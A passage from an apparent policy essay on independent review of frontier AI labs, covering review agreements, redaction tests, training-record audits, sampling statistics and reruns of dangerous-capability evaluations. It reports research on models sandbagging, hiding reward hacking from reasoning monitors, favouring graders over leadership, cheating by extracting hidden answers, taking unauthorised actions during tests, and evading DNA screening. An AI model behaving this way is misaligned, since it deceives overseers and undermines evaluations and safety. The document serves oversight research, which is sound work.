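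Courts can also demand documents. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Developers can reasonably ask reviewers to warn them of any such demand, where the law allows, and to seek a court order that limits further disclosure. But the agreement should not discourage reviewers from complying with the law.

### Conflicts of interest

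A reviewer who has seen a developer's training methods could take them to a competitor, or might go easy on the developer in the hope of a job there. Cooling-off periods, during which reviewers may not take certain jobs, can address both risks. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a senior financial role at a client. These rules protect the reviewer's judgement. AI developers also want a ban on moving to competitors, to protect their secrets.

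Few organisations can do this work, so long bans on working for a developer's competitors would make it harder to recruit reviewers. Reviewers can also point out that the developer's own employees may be free to join a competitor immediately. A ban of about a year, limited to people who saw the most sensitive material, seems a fair compromise.

Transluce's agreement requires OpenAI's approval for each embedded staff member, and OpenAI can screen for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate grounds, but a developer could use the same power to keep out its best-informed critic. Requiring written reasons for each rejection, and allowing the number of rejections to be published, would make this harder.

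Money causes the more familiar conflict. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors and that payment never depended on the results. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its project looks a lot like contract work and cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but work whose main audience is OpenAI's researchers is closer to consultancy than to outside review, and readers should not count it as a fourth independent check.

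### Legal protection for good-faith testing

A reviewer has to attack a monitor to test it properly. Without permission, this could break the developer's terms of use and possibly the law. Reviewers therefore want a written promise that the developer will not sue them, report them or end their access for honest work. Developers worry that a broad promise would also cover a reviewer who carelessly shut down a live system or took data home.

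The agreement can meet both concerns by listing the systems and methods the reviewer may use and naming a person to call when something breaks. The protection then covers everything the reviewer does within those limits, including work that embarrasses the company.

Developers also face legal risks. An evaluator may uncover something that the law requires somebody to report, or that a court later demands. Charnock and colleagues point out that when assessments are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take on this risk. Careful drafting cannot remove it entirely, because an assessment that could never reveal anything damaging would give the public no assurance.

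### Redaction and publication

Developers have good reasons to want some control over what reviewers publish. A detailed account of a monitor's weaknesses would help people evade it, and a description of training methods would help competitors. But control over the text also lets a developer remove unfavourable findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer see the report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control.

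The November agreements partly follow this model. Apollo's agreement limits redactions more strictly. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". This wording is far too broad, because nearly everything that makes an embedded assessment worthwhile is non-public. Transluce expects that the wording could limit the evidence it can share.

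Both organisations have the right to tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of the pilot. They are probably the biggest improvement on the 2025 contracts, whose terms were themselves secret. Meinke could hardly have complained publicly in December under those contracts.

The worst term prevents Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models, even though its staff will have access to at least one. The ban therefore covers internal use, which the public knows least about and where, as Apollo Research warns, some of the worst risks may arise. Delaying publication would protect OpenAI's plans almost as well as banning it. The agreement could allow publication once the model is released or after a set number of months, whichever comes first. OpenAI's 2025 contracts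 already worked a little like this, because a model counted as public if it had been released by the proposed publication date, though OpenAI still had to approve the text.

Developers also want time to repair a weakness before others read about it. This is sensible if the period has a fixed end, after which the reviewer can publish even if the repair is unfinished, leaving out details that would still help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues mention a larger concession to developers, an exit clause that lets the developer withdraw before the findings are published. A developer would be most tempted to use this clause after a bad result, so reviewers should refuse it unless they can announce the withdrawal and describe what they had examined.

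### Judging a redacted report

METR's four tests for redactions are scope, justification, balance and materiality. To see how a reader might use them, suppose a review of the sabotage case from the previous section contains this sentence: "Of our 200 attacks on the monitor, [redacted] succeeded, most of them by [redacted]."

- Scope: does each redaction go no further than the secret it protects? The method of attack may need to stay secret, but the number of successes probably does not.
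- Justification: has the developer given a reason that fits? "This would help someone evade the monitor" fits the method, but is a poor reason for hiding the number.
- Balance: do the redactions remove good and bad news alike? If the monitor's failures disappear while its successes remain, the report misleads readers even though every remaining sentence is true.
- Materiality: would the missing text change a reader's conclusion? The number would, since 2 successes and 120 successes support very different views of the monitor.

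Readers can often apply the first two tests themselves if the developer marks each redaction and gives a reason for it. The last two require someone who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions, so Charnock and colleagues want the evaluator to say whether any redaction is material to the report's conclusions.

A reviewer's statement about redactions is most useful when it is specific. "The redactions do not affect our conclusions" is better than nothing, but readers learn more from "We saw the number of successful attacks, and it supports our conclusion that the monitor is unreliable." Developers can also replace a precise figure with a range, which often protects the secret without losing the meaning.

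The statement requires readers to trust the reviewer instead of the developer, which is one reason the conflict-of-interest clause matters. It also covers only what the reviewer saw. A reviewer can honestly report that a developer redacted nothing important from a document and still not know what the developer never handed over.

### Escalation

Disputes will arise even under a careful agreement, and some findings will be too urgent to wait for a report. Developers prefer to deal with these privately, partly because an early alarm may turn out to be false. Reviewers worry that their contact at the company may work for the manager whose decision is in question.

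Transluce takes disputes about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate them to executives and to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that provides independent oversight. Transluce can go straight to this committee if the earlier steps fail. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so somebody with authority over the company will see the results on internal-only models. This is a real safeguard, although the public will have to trust the committee to act on the findings.

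Charnock and colleagues would also require the developer to make a named senior employee formally accountable for the response and to publish which recommendations it intended to adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. They propose that, as embedded assessments mature, particularly serious concerns left unresolved inside the company be escalated to a government body. Transluce's published terms include no such step. A developer might accept one if the agreement named the agency and allowed disclosure to it only in cases of serious danger.

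Each step also needs a time limit, because discussions can otherwise outlast a four-month assessment. Chen objected that Meinke had gone public while discussions were continuing. If the agreement gave OpenAI, say, ten working days to answer a complaint about access, the company would have a fair chance to respond first, and Apollo would know when it was free to speak publicly.

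## Checking training records and intermediate versions of the model

The selected checkpoints that OpenAI offered its assessors in November are useful because tendencies that were easy to see earlier in training can be hard to see in the finished model. For example, halfway through reinforcement learning, a model might start writing in its chain of thought that it will fake a result because nobody checks. Staff notice and train it on example conversations in which a model reports its results honestly, and the remarks stop. The extra training may have removed the tendency or only taught the model not to mention it, and a reviewer who tests the final checkpoint could get the same clean answers either way.

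Rewards can also favour concealment directly. If a grader penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer using the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning, and the second change may be easier to learn.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes when checking a model's training history would matter most. A scheming model escapes detection at the final checkpoint only if it avoids visible misbehaviour while oversight is effective, and if nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict how it would act in other circumstances. Earlier checkpoints help if the model was worse at hiding its scheming then, or if its reasoning was still readable. Apollo thinks this is likely but is very uncertain. Scheming that nobody could detect at any point in training would escape checks of both the final and earlier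 checkpoints.

### Evidence from the checkpoints of o3

The most detailed public evidence comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tested checkpoints from part of o3's reinforcement learning. This part focused on capabilities and came before any safety training. The share of alignment test runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment environments. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Later checkpoints were not significantly better at distinguishing real transcripts from test transcripts when asked, so the model may have become more inclined to think about tests without becoming better at recognizing them.

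Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured what they call metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. It increased on both kinds of test. In one environment it increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase there. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, reasoning about evaluation grew over training when the model read that a high score would block its deployment, but not when it read that a low score would.

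A reviewer who tests only the released model would miss how its behaviour differs from that of a late checkpoint. In a test that pushes the model to falsify a log, the late checkpoint misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and metagamed in 54.9%, compared with 0.7% and 2.7% for the released o3. Safety training may have taught o3 to behave well for good reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. In the sandbagging test, both rates were higher in the released model, with misbehaviour rising from 1.7% to 10.8% and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%, so a developer that published only the log test would seem to have solved a problem that the sandbagging test shows remains.

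These figures count only the reasoning that the model wrote down, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya chose which environments to study most closely partly for technical convenience. But they report increases similar to o3's in OpenAI's more recent training runs, and *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) found one in an open model. That model's developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training, so Bharadwaj and Kirk needed no agreement with a developer to study them. They ran the same 444 safety prompts eight times on each checkpoint and found almost no evaluation awareness during pretraining. When they compared two versions that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, the version trained for longer voiced evaluation awareness roughly twice as often.

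Written reasoning is also weak evidence because it may not reveal what the model would have done if its grader had wanted something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what o3's checkpoints believed. They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of a checkpoint on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

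| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, against the stated wishes of the company's leadership. Højmark and colleagues found the same upward trend on average across 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, although its strength varied. They also applied the method to models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right party.

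The absolute percentages are less reliable than the gaps between them. Both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general. The study also covers only coding tasks and checkpoints without safety training, so it does not establish how the released o3 behaves. Most importantly for a reviewer, the method requires further training of each checkpoint, which query access does not allow. Describing the grader's preferences in a prompt works less well, because a capable model may recognise the test.

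### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally included a model's written reasoning when it penalised the model for taking shortcuts during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from an existing small run, not part of any production model, that Google analysed to estimate the effect of training on the reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

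Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Someone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

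In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning was therefore the likely cause, though two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. The accident also shows why a reviewer should ask for the code that passes text to each grader. Staff may mistakenly believe that no grader sees the chain of thought, and a developer has already had to correct an assurance about training pressure on Claude's reasoning.

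### Records to request

Each kind of training record answers a different question, and most become more useful in combination.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of all environments, with the graders' code | What each task rewarded, and whether a grader could see the reasoning | How much each environment shaped the model, unless the list gives the number of attempts |
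| History of reward changes | When a penalty or bonus began, so that the reviewer can test checkpoints from before and after | Whether the change had the intended effect |
| Data sources, filters and added example conversations | What staff meant to remove, and whether they added examples of clean-looking reasoning | What the filters missed, unless the reviewer also samples the data that passed |
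| Configuration changes, restarts and abandoned branches | Which sequence of steps led to the final model | Why staff took each step, if nobody wrote it down |
| Test results for every checkpoint | When a tendency appeared and when it stopped being visible | Whether it went away or became harder to see |
| Random sample of training transcripts, with scores | Whether the model earned rewards for bad behaviour on real training tasks | Behaviour too rare to appear in the sample |

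Suppose test results show reward hacking falling from 12% to 1% between two neighbouring checkpoints. The fall is reassuring if the configuration log shows that staff repaired a faulty grader and restarted training from a point before the problem arose. If the log shows that they left the grader unchanged and added 5,000 conversations with tidy reasoning to the training data, the reviewer should check whether the model is still hacking without mentioning it.

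Reviewers need the raw transcripts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found only through extensive reading that o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was grading or overseeing it. A developer's summary based on a search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed much of this.

### From tests the developer runs to direct inspection

Few developers will hand over all of these records to an outsider at once. Apollo Research proposes building up access through three kinds of assessment, and the lightest could start immediately.

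Checkpoint evaluations require no training data. In the simplest version, the evaluator supplies a fixed set of tests, the developer runs them on its own checkpoints, and the evaluator receives the transcripts. The developer doesn't have to share its models, but it does have to run the evaluator's code, which it can scan first and confine to an isolated machine. But the evaluator cannot follow up on a strange answer and has to trust the developer to test the right checkpoints. Apollo prefers a version in which the evaluator queries the checkpoints through an interface and can change the tests along the way.

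Data inspections cover the example conversations, the environments and graders, and the transcripts of training attempts. Apollo gives a good reason to include the transcripts. A checkpoint might fake good behaviour in an artificial test, but it would be much more worrying if the model had done so on its actual training tasks and repeatedly earned rewards for it. Reviewers can only find out whether that happened by reading the training transcripts.

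Process reviews examine how staff responded to what they saw. The developer would record what prompted each restart, added dataset or repaired grader. Apollo is concerned that a series of sensible repairs can add up to a harmful pressure. If staff respond to alarming reasoning often enough by training on nicer-looking reasoning, the result is hard to distinguish from penalising the alarming reasoning directly.

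Trade secrets are the main obstacle, and Apollo separates secrets that are valuable only in bulk from those that can be stated in a sentence. Millions of transcripts would help a competitor copy a model, but a developer can keep them on its own machines and limit how much data leaves. An algorithmic trick is harder to protect because the evaluator will remember it, so the developer must rely on a confidentiality agreement. For a pilot, Apollo suggests inspecting an outdated run, or only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Alternatively, the evaluator could write instructions for an AI model that scores the data inside the company. The evaluator would then receive only the scores and perhaps some of the highest-scoring examples.

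Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in making them standard. But it acknowledges that nobody knows how to test properly for scheming, even with perfect access, or how much corrective training is too much. The time assessments take is a weaker objection, because they can run alongside training and need not delay a release.

Process reviews look like the best place to start. Apollo considers trade secrets much less of an obstacle to these reviews than to data inspections, and the reviews address the possibility that staff fixed only the visible signs of a problem. But the developer would write the log, so the reviewer should compare it with the restarts and changes that the training software recorded automatically.

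### How many environments to inspect

A large training run may use far more environments than anyone can read, so a reviewer has to sample them. If a share *p* of the environments is faulty, one random draw misses the faults with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one faulty environment is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

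The table shows the sample needed for a 95% chance, and the time it would take one person at twenty minutes per environment.

| Share of environments that are faulty | Sample needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 hours |

As a rule of thumb, the sample has to be about three divided by the fault rate. The total number of environments hardly matters unless it is small. If 10 of 1,000 environments are faulty, a sample of about 260 is enough. A thousand hours is six months' work for one person, but about a quarter of the time available to a team of six over four months, the size of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI.

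A reviewer who checks 299 environments and finds no faults can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% are faulty. In a run that used 50,000 environments, nearly 500 could still be faulty. The formula also holds only if the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who spots only half of them needs to check about 600 environments to reach the same conclusion. Developers use some environments more than others, so it is usually better to draw training attempts at random and inspect the environments they came from. The result then describes the share of training that took place in faulty environments.

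The reviewer has to draw the sample at random, because the formula holds only for random samples. If a reviewer asks the developer for 300 "representative" environments, the developer may send the best documented ones, even with no intention to deceive, and somebody has probably already checked those. The developer should finalize the list of environments before the reviewer draws random numbers, so that nobody can tidy up the chosen environments or replace them.

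The list must also be complete. If a team trained on 400 broken environments in March and deleted them from the list in April, even a perfect sample of the April list would include none of them, although they helped shape the model. The reviewer can compare the list with the environment names in the training transcripts and ask about any name that appears only in the transcripts.

Some harmful training pressures don't come from a faulty environment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw very little successful reward hacking in o3's training environments while metagaming increased. A reviewer who searched only for broken graders could have approved that run. Thinking about the grader may raise reward slightly across hundreds of sound environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical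 framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such tools may eventually detect pressures that are too weak to notice in any single environment. Until then, reviewers need checkpoint tests as well as a sample of environments.

### Proving which training produced a model

Even with a complete list and a random sample, the reviewer still has to rely on the developer's word that the recorded training produced the model under review. Several techniques could in principle prove that it did.

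The most straightforward way to check training records is to repeat parts of the training. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and gives the reviewer a hash of each one, and of the data and code used in between. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. Afterwards the reviewer picks some of the intervals at random. A computer that both sides trust loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint.

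The sampling formula applies here too. If a run has 1,000 intervals of equal length, repeating 30 of them takes 3% of the original computation and has about a 96% chance of catching a developer who misdescribed a tenth of the run. If the original run cost $500 million, the repeated intervals would cost $15 million. The chance of catching a single misdescribed interval is only 3%, and one interval could be enough to train in a hidden behaviour. Storing the checkpoints is also expensive. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights can take up about 12 terabytes, including the extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps, so 1,000 of them would take up about 12 petabytes.

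Repeating training exactly is also difficult, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time. This produces small rounding differences that grow as training continues. The comparison has to tolerate these differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide a change within the tolerance. Reinforcement learning is even harder to check, because the model generates its own training data through random attempts. The reviewer would have to check both that the stored attempts came from that checkpoint and that training on those attempts and their scores produces the new weights.

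Statistical tests require much less computation. A model usually predicts text it has recently trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. If this advantage appears between two checkpoints for the data the developer says it used in that interval, that supports the developer's account. It is weak evidence that the developer used nothing else, since a small amount of undisclosed data would hardly affect predictions on the disclosed data.

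A zero-knowledge proof would protect secrets best. It is a cryptographic way to show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, so the data and weights could stay private. But producing the proof takes far more computing power than the training it covers, and early demonstrations used networks with only millions of weights. Even if the proof took a thousand times as much computation as the training, proving a 100-day run would keep the same computers busy for more than 270 years.

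These techniques would all confirm that the developer trained the model as stated, even if that training included mistakes. A run with Google's accidental penalty would have passed, because the penalty was part of the training. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their limited time on the graders, the checkpoints and the log of interventions. Developers should still start recording hashes now, because a hash made after the run cannot prove that nobody changed the file in the meantime.

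## Repeating the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities

The claim that a model is too weak to do serious harm usually rests on test scores. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the model attempts tasks such as troubleshooting a virology experiment or breaking into a simulated company network. If it fails most of them, the developer argues that it could not cause the corresponding harm. A reviewer can check this part of a safety case more directly than most, by running the test again.

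### Why a capable model can score badly

A model may score low because the testers gave it too few resources. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of one resource, the number of tokens (fragments of text) that an agent can use before the test stops. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Extra tokens don't always help, and on a health benchmark every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. A low score is therefore more convincing if the developer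 can show that extra tokens had stopped raising it.

The model may also hold back, often openly by refusing to answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found that Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a test about dangerous pathogens. It still outscored a pre-release version of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer, although those may have been easier. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is harder to spot because its wrong answers can look like ordinary mistakes.

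Sometimes the test is at fault. OpenAI dropped one test of AI research ability partly because some of its problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from AISI's own tests and found refusals and faults in tool use.

### Rerunning a test step by step

The reviewer starts by obtaining everything that could affect the score:

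- the tasks, including any that the developer left out, and the grader's code
- the prompts and the harness, which is the software through which the model uses tools
- the limits on tokens and time, and the number of attempts
- the exact checkpoint and its settings
- the rules for scoring refusals, crashes and cheating.

Scoring rules alone can decide whether a model crosses a developer's warning threshold. On OpenAI's test of the practical know-how needed to create a biological threat, GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as failures and 83.8% when they counted as successes. OpenAI's warning threshold is 80%. The choice of tasks can also change the results. When METR (2026) updated its suite of software tasks in January, its estimate of the length of task that GPT-5 could complete rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

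Developers rarely publish all of these details. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the results of automatically graded question sets. These made up about half of OpenAI's biorisk tests and 40% of Anthropic's.

Before running any tests, the reviewer should read the original transcripts. These can show whether the model failed because it ran out of tokens, lost access to a tool or refused, and whether it succeeded by cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the length of task that Sol could complete half the time depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating.

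| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own tests.

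Transcripts can also show that a model partly helped with a request after refusing it. When SecureBio asked GPT-5.5 to plan a protein design with possible harmful uses, the model declined in every run, but in many of them it then researched an "alternative" plan that met much of the original request.

Next, the reviewer should try to reproduce the reported score without changing anything. If the reviewer changes the harness and budget straight away, nobody can tell whether a different result comes from those changes or from an undocumented setting in the original test. OpenAI and SecureBio got similar scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on virology questions that SecureBio wrote. OpenAI reported 55.5%, and SecureBio's best configuration scored 53.5%. OpenAI describes 350 questions and SecureBio 322, so they probably did not run exactly the same test, but the two-point gap suggests that neither made a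 serious error.

The reviewer should only then try to beat the score, using a larger budget, a better harness, more attempts, fine-tuning or a helpful-only version that doesn't refuse, which OpenAI calls "railfree". In one task in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model had to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The version intended for launch refused outright. The railfree version set a new record, evading a commercial screening algorithm in the large majority of attempts, but it used a known method that would be inconvenient in practice.

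If the developer claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the relevant test result is the one from the version trained not to refuse, since a thief or a skilled attacker might get past the refusals. The developer could object that ordinary users will never have this version, but that point concerns the risk after release and belongs in the part of the safety case about safeguards. The reviewer should also compare the two versions on harmless tasks, because training a model not to refuse could make it less capable.

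Irregular, a security company, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber safeguards used at launch. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model met 19 of 197 objectives on real, current software and devices, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. It struggled against hardened targets, which is consistent with OpenAI's finding that the model could not complete a full attack on such targets. In this case, the outside test supported OpenAI's rating.

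### A worked example

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 12 of 50 tasks, or 24%. A reviewer reruns the test with a larger budget and a railfree version and gets 21 of 50, or 42%. The gap is 18 percentage points. If the two runs were separate samples of tasks, its standard error would be

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 50 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 50) ≈ 0.092,

or about 9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 36 points, so 50 tasks barely separate the two results. Halving the standard error would take 200 tasks.

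But both runs used the same tasks, so the reviewer can compare them task by task. Tasks with the same outcome in both runs don't help show which set-up is better. If the set-ups were equally good, each remaining task would be equally likely to favour either one. The table shows two ways the same totals could arise.

| | Consistent improvement | Scattered results |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both runs | 11 | 4 |
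| Solved only by the reviewer | 10 | 17 |
| Solved only by the developer | 1 | 8 |
| Solved in neither | 28 | 21 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if the set-ups were equally good | About 1% | About 11% |

The consistent pattern is fairly strong evidence that the reviewer's set-up brought out more of the model's ability. The scattered pattern suggests that the result of any single attempt depends heavily on luck, so the reviewer should run every task perhaps ten times with each set-up before drawing a conclusion.

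Suppose the results are consistent, and the reviewer reads both transcripts for each of the ten tasks that the model solved only in the reviewer's run. In the developer's run, the model ran out of tokens on five of them, refused three and lacked a software library for one. On the tenth, the model cheated in the reviewer's run. Without that task, the reviewer's score falls to 20, and the chance of a split this uneven rises to about 2%. The transcripts show why the scores differ, which the statistics could not. Because the safety case makes a claim about what the model *cannot* do, the reviewer should count every task that it solved honestly in either run, for a total of 21.

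The calculation assumes that the reviewer chose the set-up in advance. A reviewer who tries twenty harnesses and reports the best will find some improvement by luck, so the reviewer needs to test the best harness again on tasks held back from the first round. SecureBio keeps a private set of tasks like this, which also helps it notice when a model does suspiciously well on the other tasks.

Small samples limit real evaluations as well. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time.

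### When the model recognises the test

An exact rerun repeats any clues that the model is being tested. If the model recognises them and deliberately underperforms, the developer and the reviewer will get the same low score, and the second result will wrongly appear to confirm the first.

This problem is growing. OpenAI found that, in a suite of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about how it would be graded or monitored more often than GPT-5.5 did, continuing the rise seen across o3's checkpoints. Moving the test to the reviewer's own computers may not help. AISI ran an agent in a sandbox on its research platform, and despite some countermeasures the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

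OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model's output mentions being tested much like contaminated tests, whose answers were in the training data. This makes sense for tests of good behaviour. In a capability test, though, a model that notices the grader may try harder, so the reviewer needs to find out whether recognising the test lowers the score. One way is to vary the stated consequences of a high score, as in the sandbagging test on o3. Another is to fine-tune the model on a few correct solutions. A sudden jump in its score on unrelated tasks of the same kind would suggest that it already had the ability.

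More realistic tests also help. OpenAI replays real conversations and has the new model write the last reply. It found that the model almost never reasoned about grading in these replays. But few real users ask for help with every stage of a network attack, so this method is better for testing everyday behaviour than rare and dangerous abilities.

A chain of thought that doesn't mention testing is only weak evidence that the model didn't notice it was being tested. OpenAI also measures how often a model can follow instructions to alter its written reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. For reasoning about 5,000 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are low, but an increase makes it more likely that future models will be able to hide that they have noticed a test.

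### How much access and time to request

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time. They wrote it partly because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. They define three access levels (ALs), each of which includes the access given at the levels below it.

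| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, the option to switch off filters | Fine-tuning, control of sampling, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Full view of internal activity, custom training methods, direct access to filters |
| Information | System prompt, available tools, topics in the training data, the developer's assertions about its own tests | Detailed test methods, settings used when the model runs | Full internal test reports and transcripts, breakdown of training data, harness design |
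| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, especially if release depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code and AL2 as "clearly within reach" for developers today. OpenAI and Anthropic have already provided some of the access in AL2. They have given AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their filters, along with details of how the filters work and their known weaknesses.

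Most of the model access that a rerun requires is available at AL1, and fine-tuning at AL2, but the original transcripts are available only from AL3. Developers can offer different levels for different kinds of access, so a reviewer should ask for AL2 access to the model and AL3 information about the tests under review. The transcripts of a few tests reveal far less about how to build the model than full access to its internal activity would.

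Evaluators have often had much less than 20 days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays. It ran its standard tests and about 22 hours of expert conversations, but the model refused so often on most of the protein design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining results. A week may be enough to repeat a test, but it leaves little time to diagnose failures, build a better harness and try again.

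### Hazardous content, cost and delay

Developers worry that test transcripts could contain working cyberattacks or details about pathogens, and that a railfree model could help anyone who got hold of it do harm. Recent accidents give them some reason for caution. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a vulnerability in an outside service. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's own test systems, so keeping tests inside the company does not remove the danger. It is safer to run railfree models on isolated machines without internet access, whoever is testing them. Reviewers can also leave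 hazardous details out of their public reports, as Irregular and SecureBio do. Classified test material needs stricter arrangements.

Cost is a more manageable problem. Ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, would use at most 25 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million, that is $50,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer but not for a small nonprofit. Developers can supply the tokens, as they do for METR. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. AISI has also released a tool that stops running a test once the estimate is precise enough. Staff time may be scarcer than money. To save it, Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person.

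The strongest objection to giving reviewers twenty business days is that it can delay a release, and the model may change so much in that time that the reviewer ends up testing an outdated version. But much of the work can start earlier. A reviewer can obtain the tasks, read transcripts and repair the harness using an earlier checkpoint, then repeat the most informative tasks on the final one. If time is still short, a reviewer with access to word probabilities can get a precise estimate from fewer attempts. A developer that allows only a week should present the resulting score as a minimum. OpenAI already describes its own capability results as a "lower bound".

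## Checking claims about a model's internal workings

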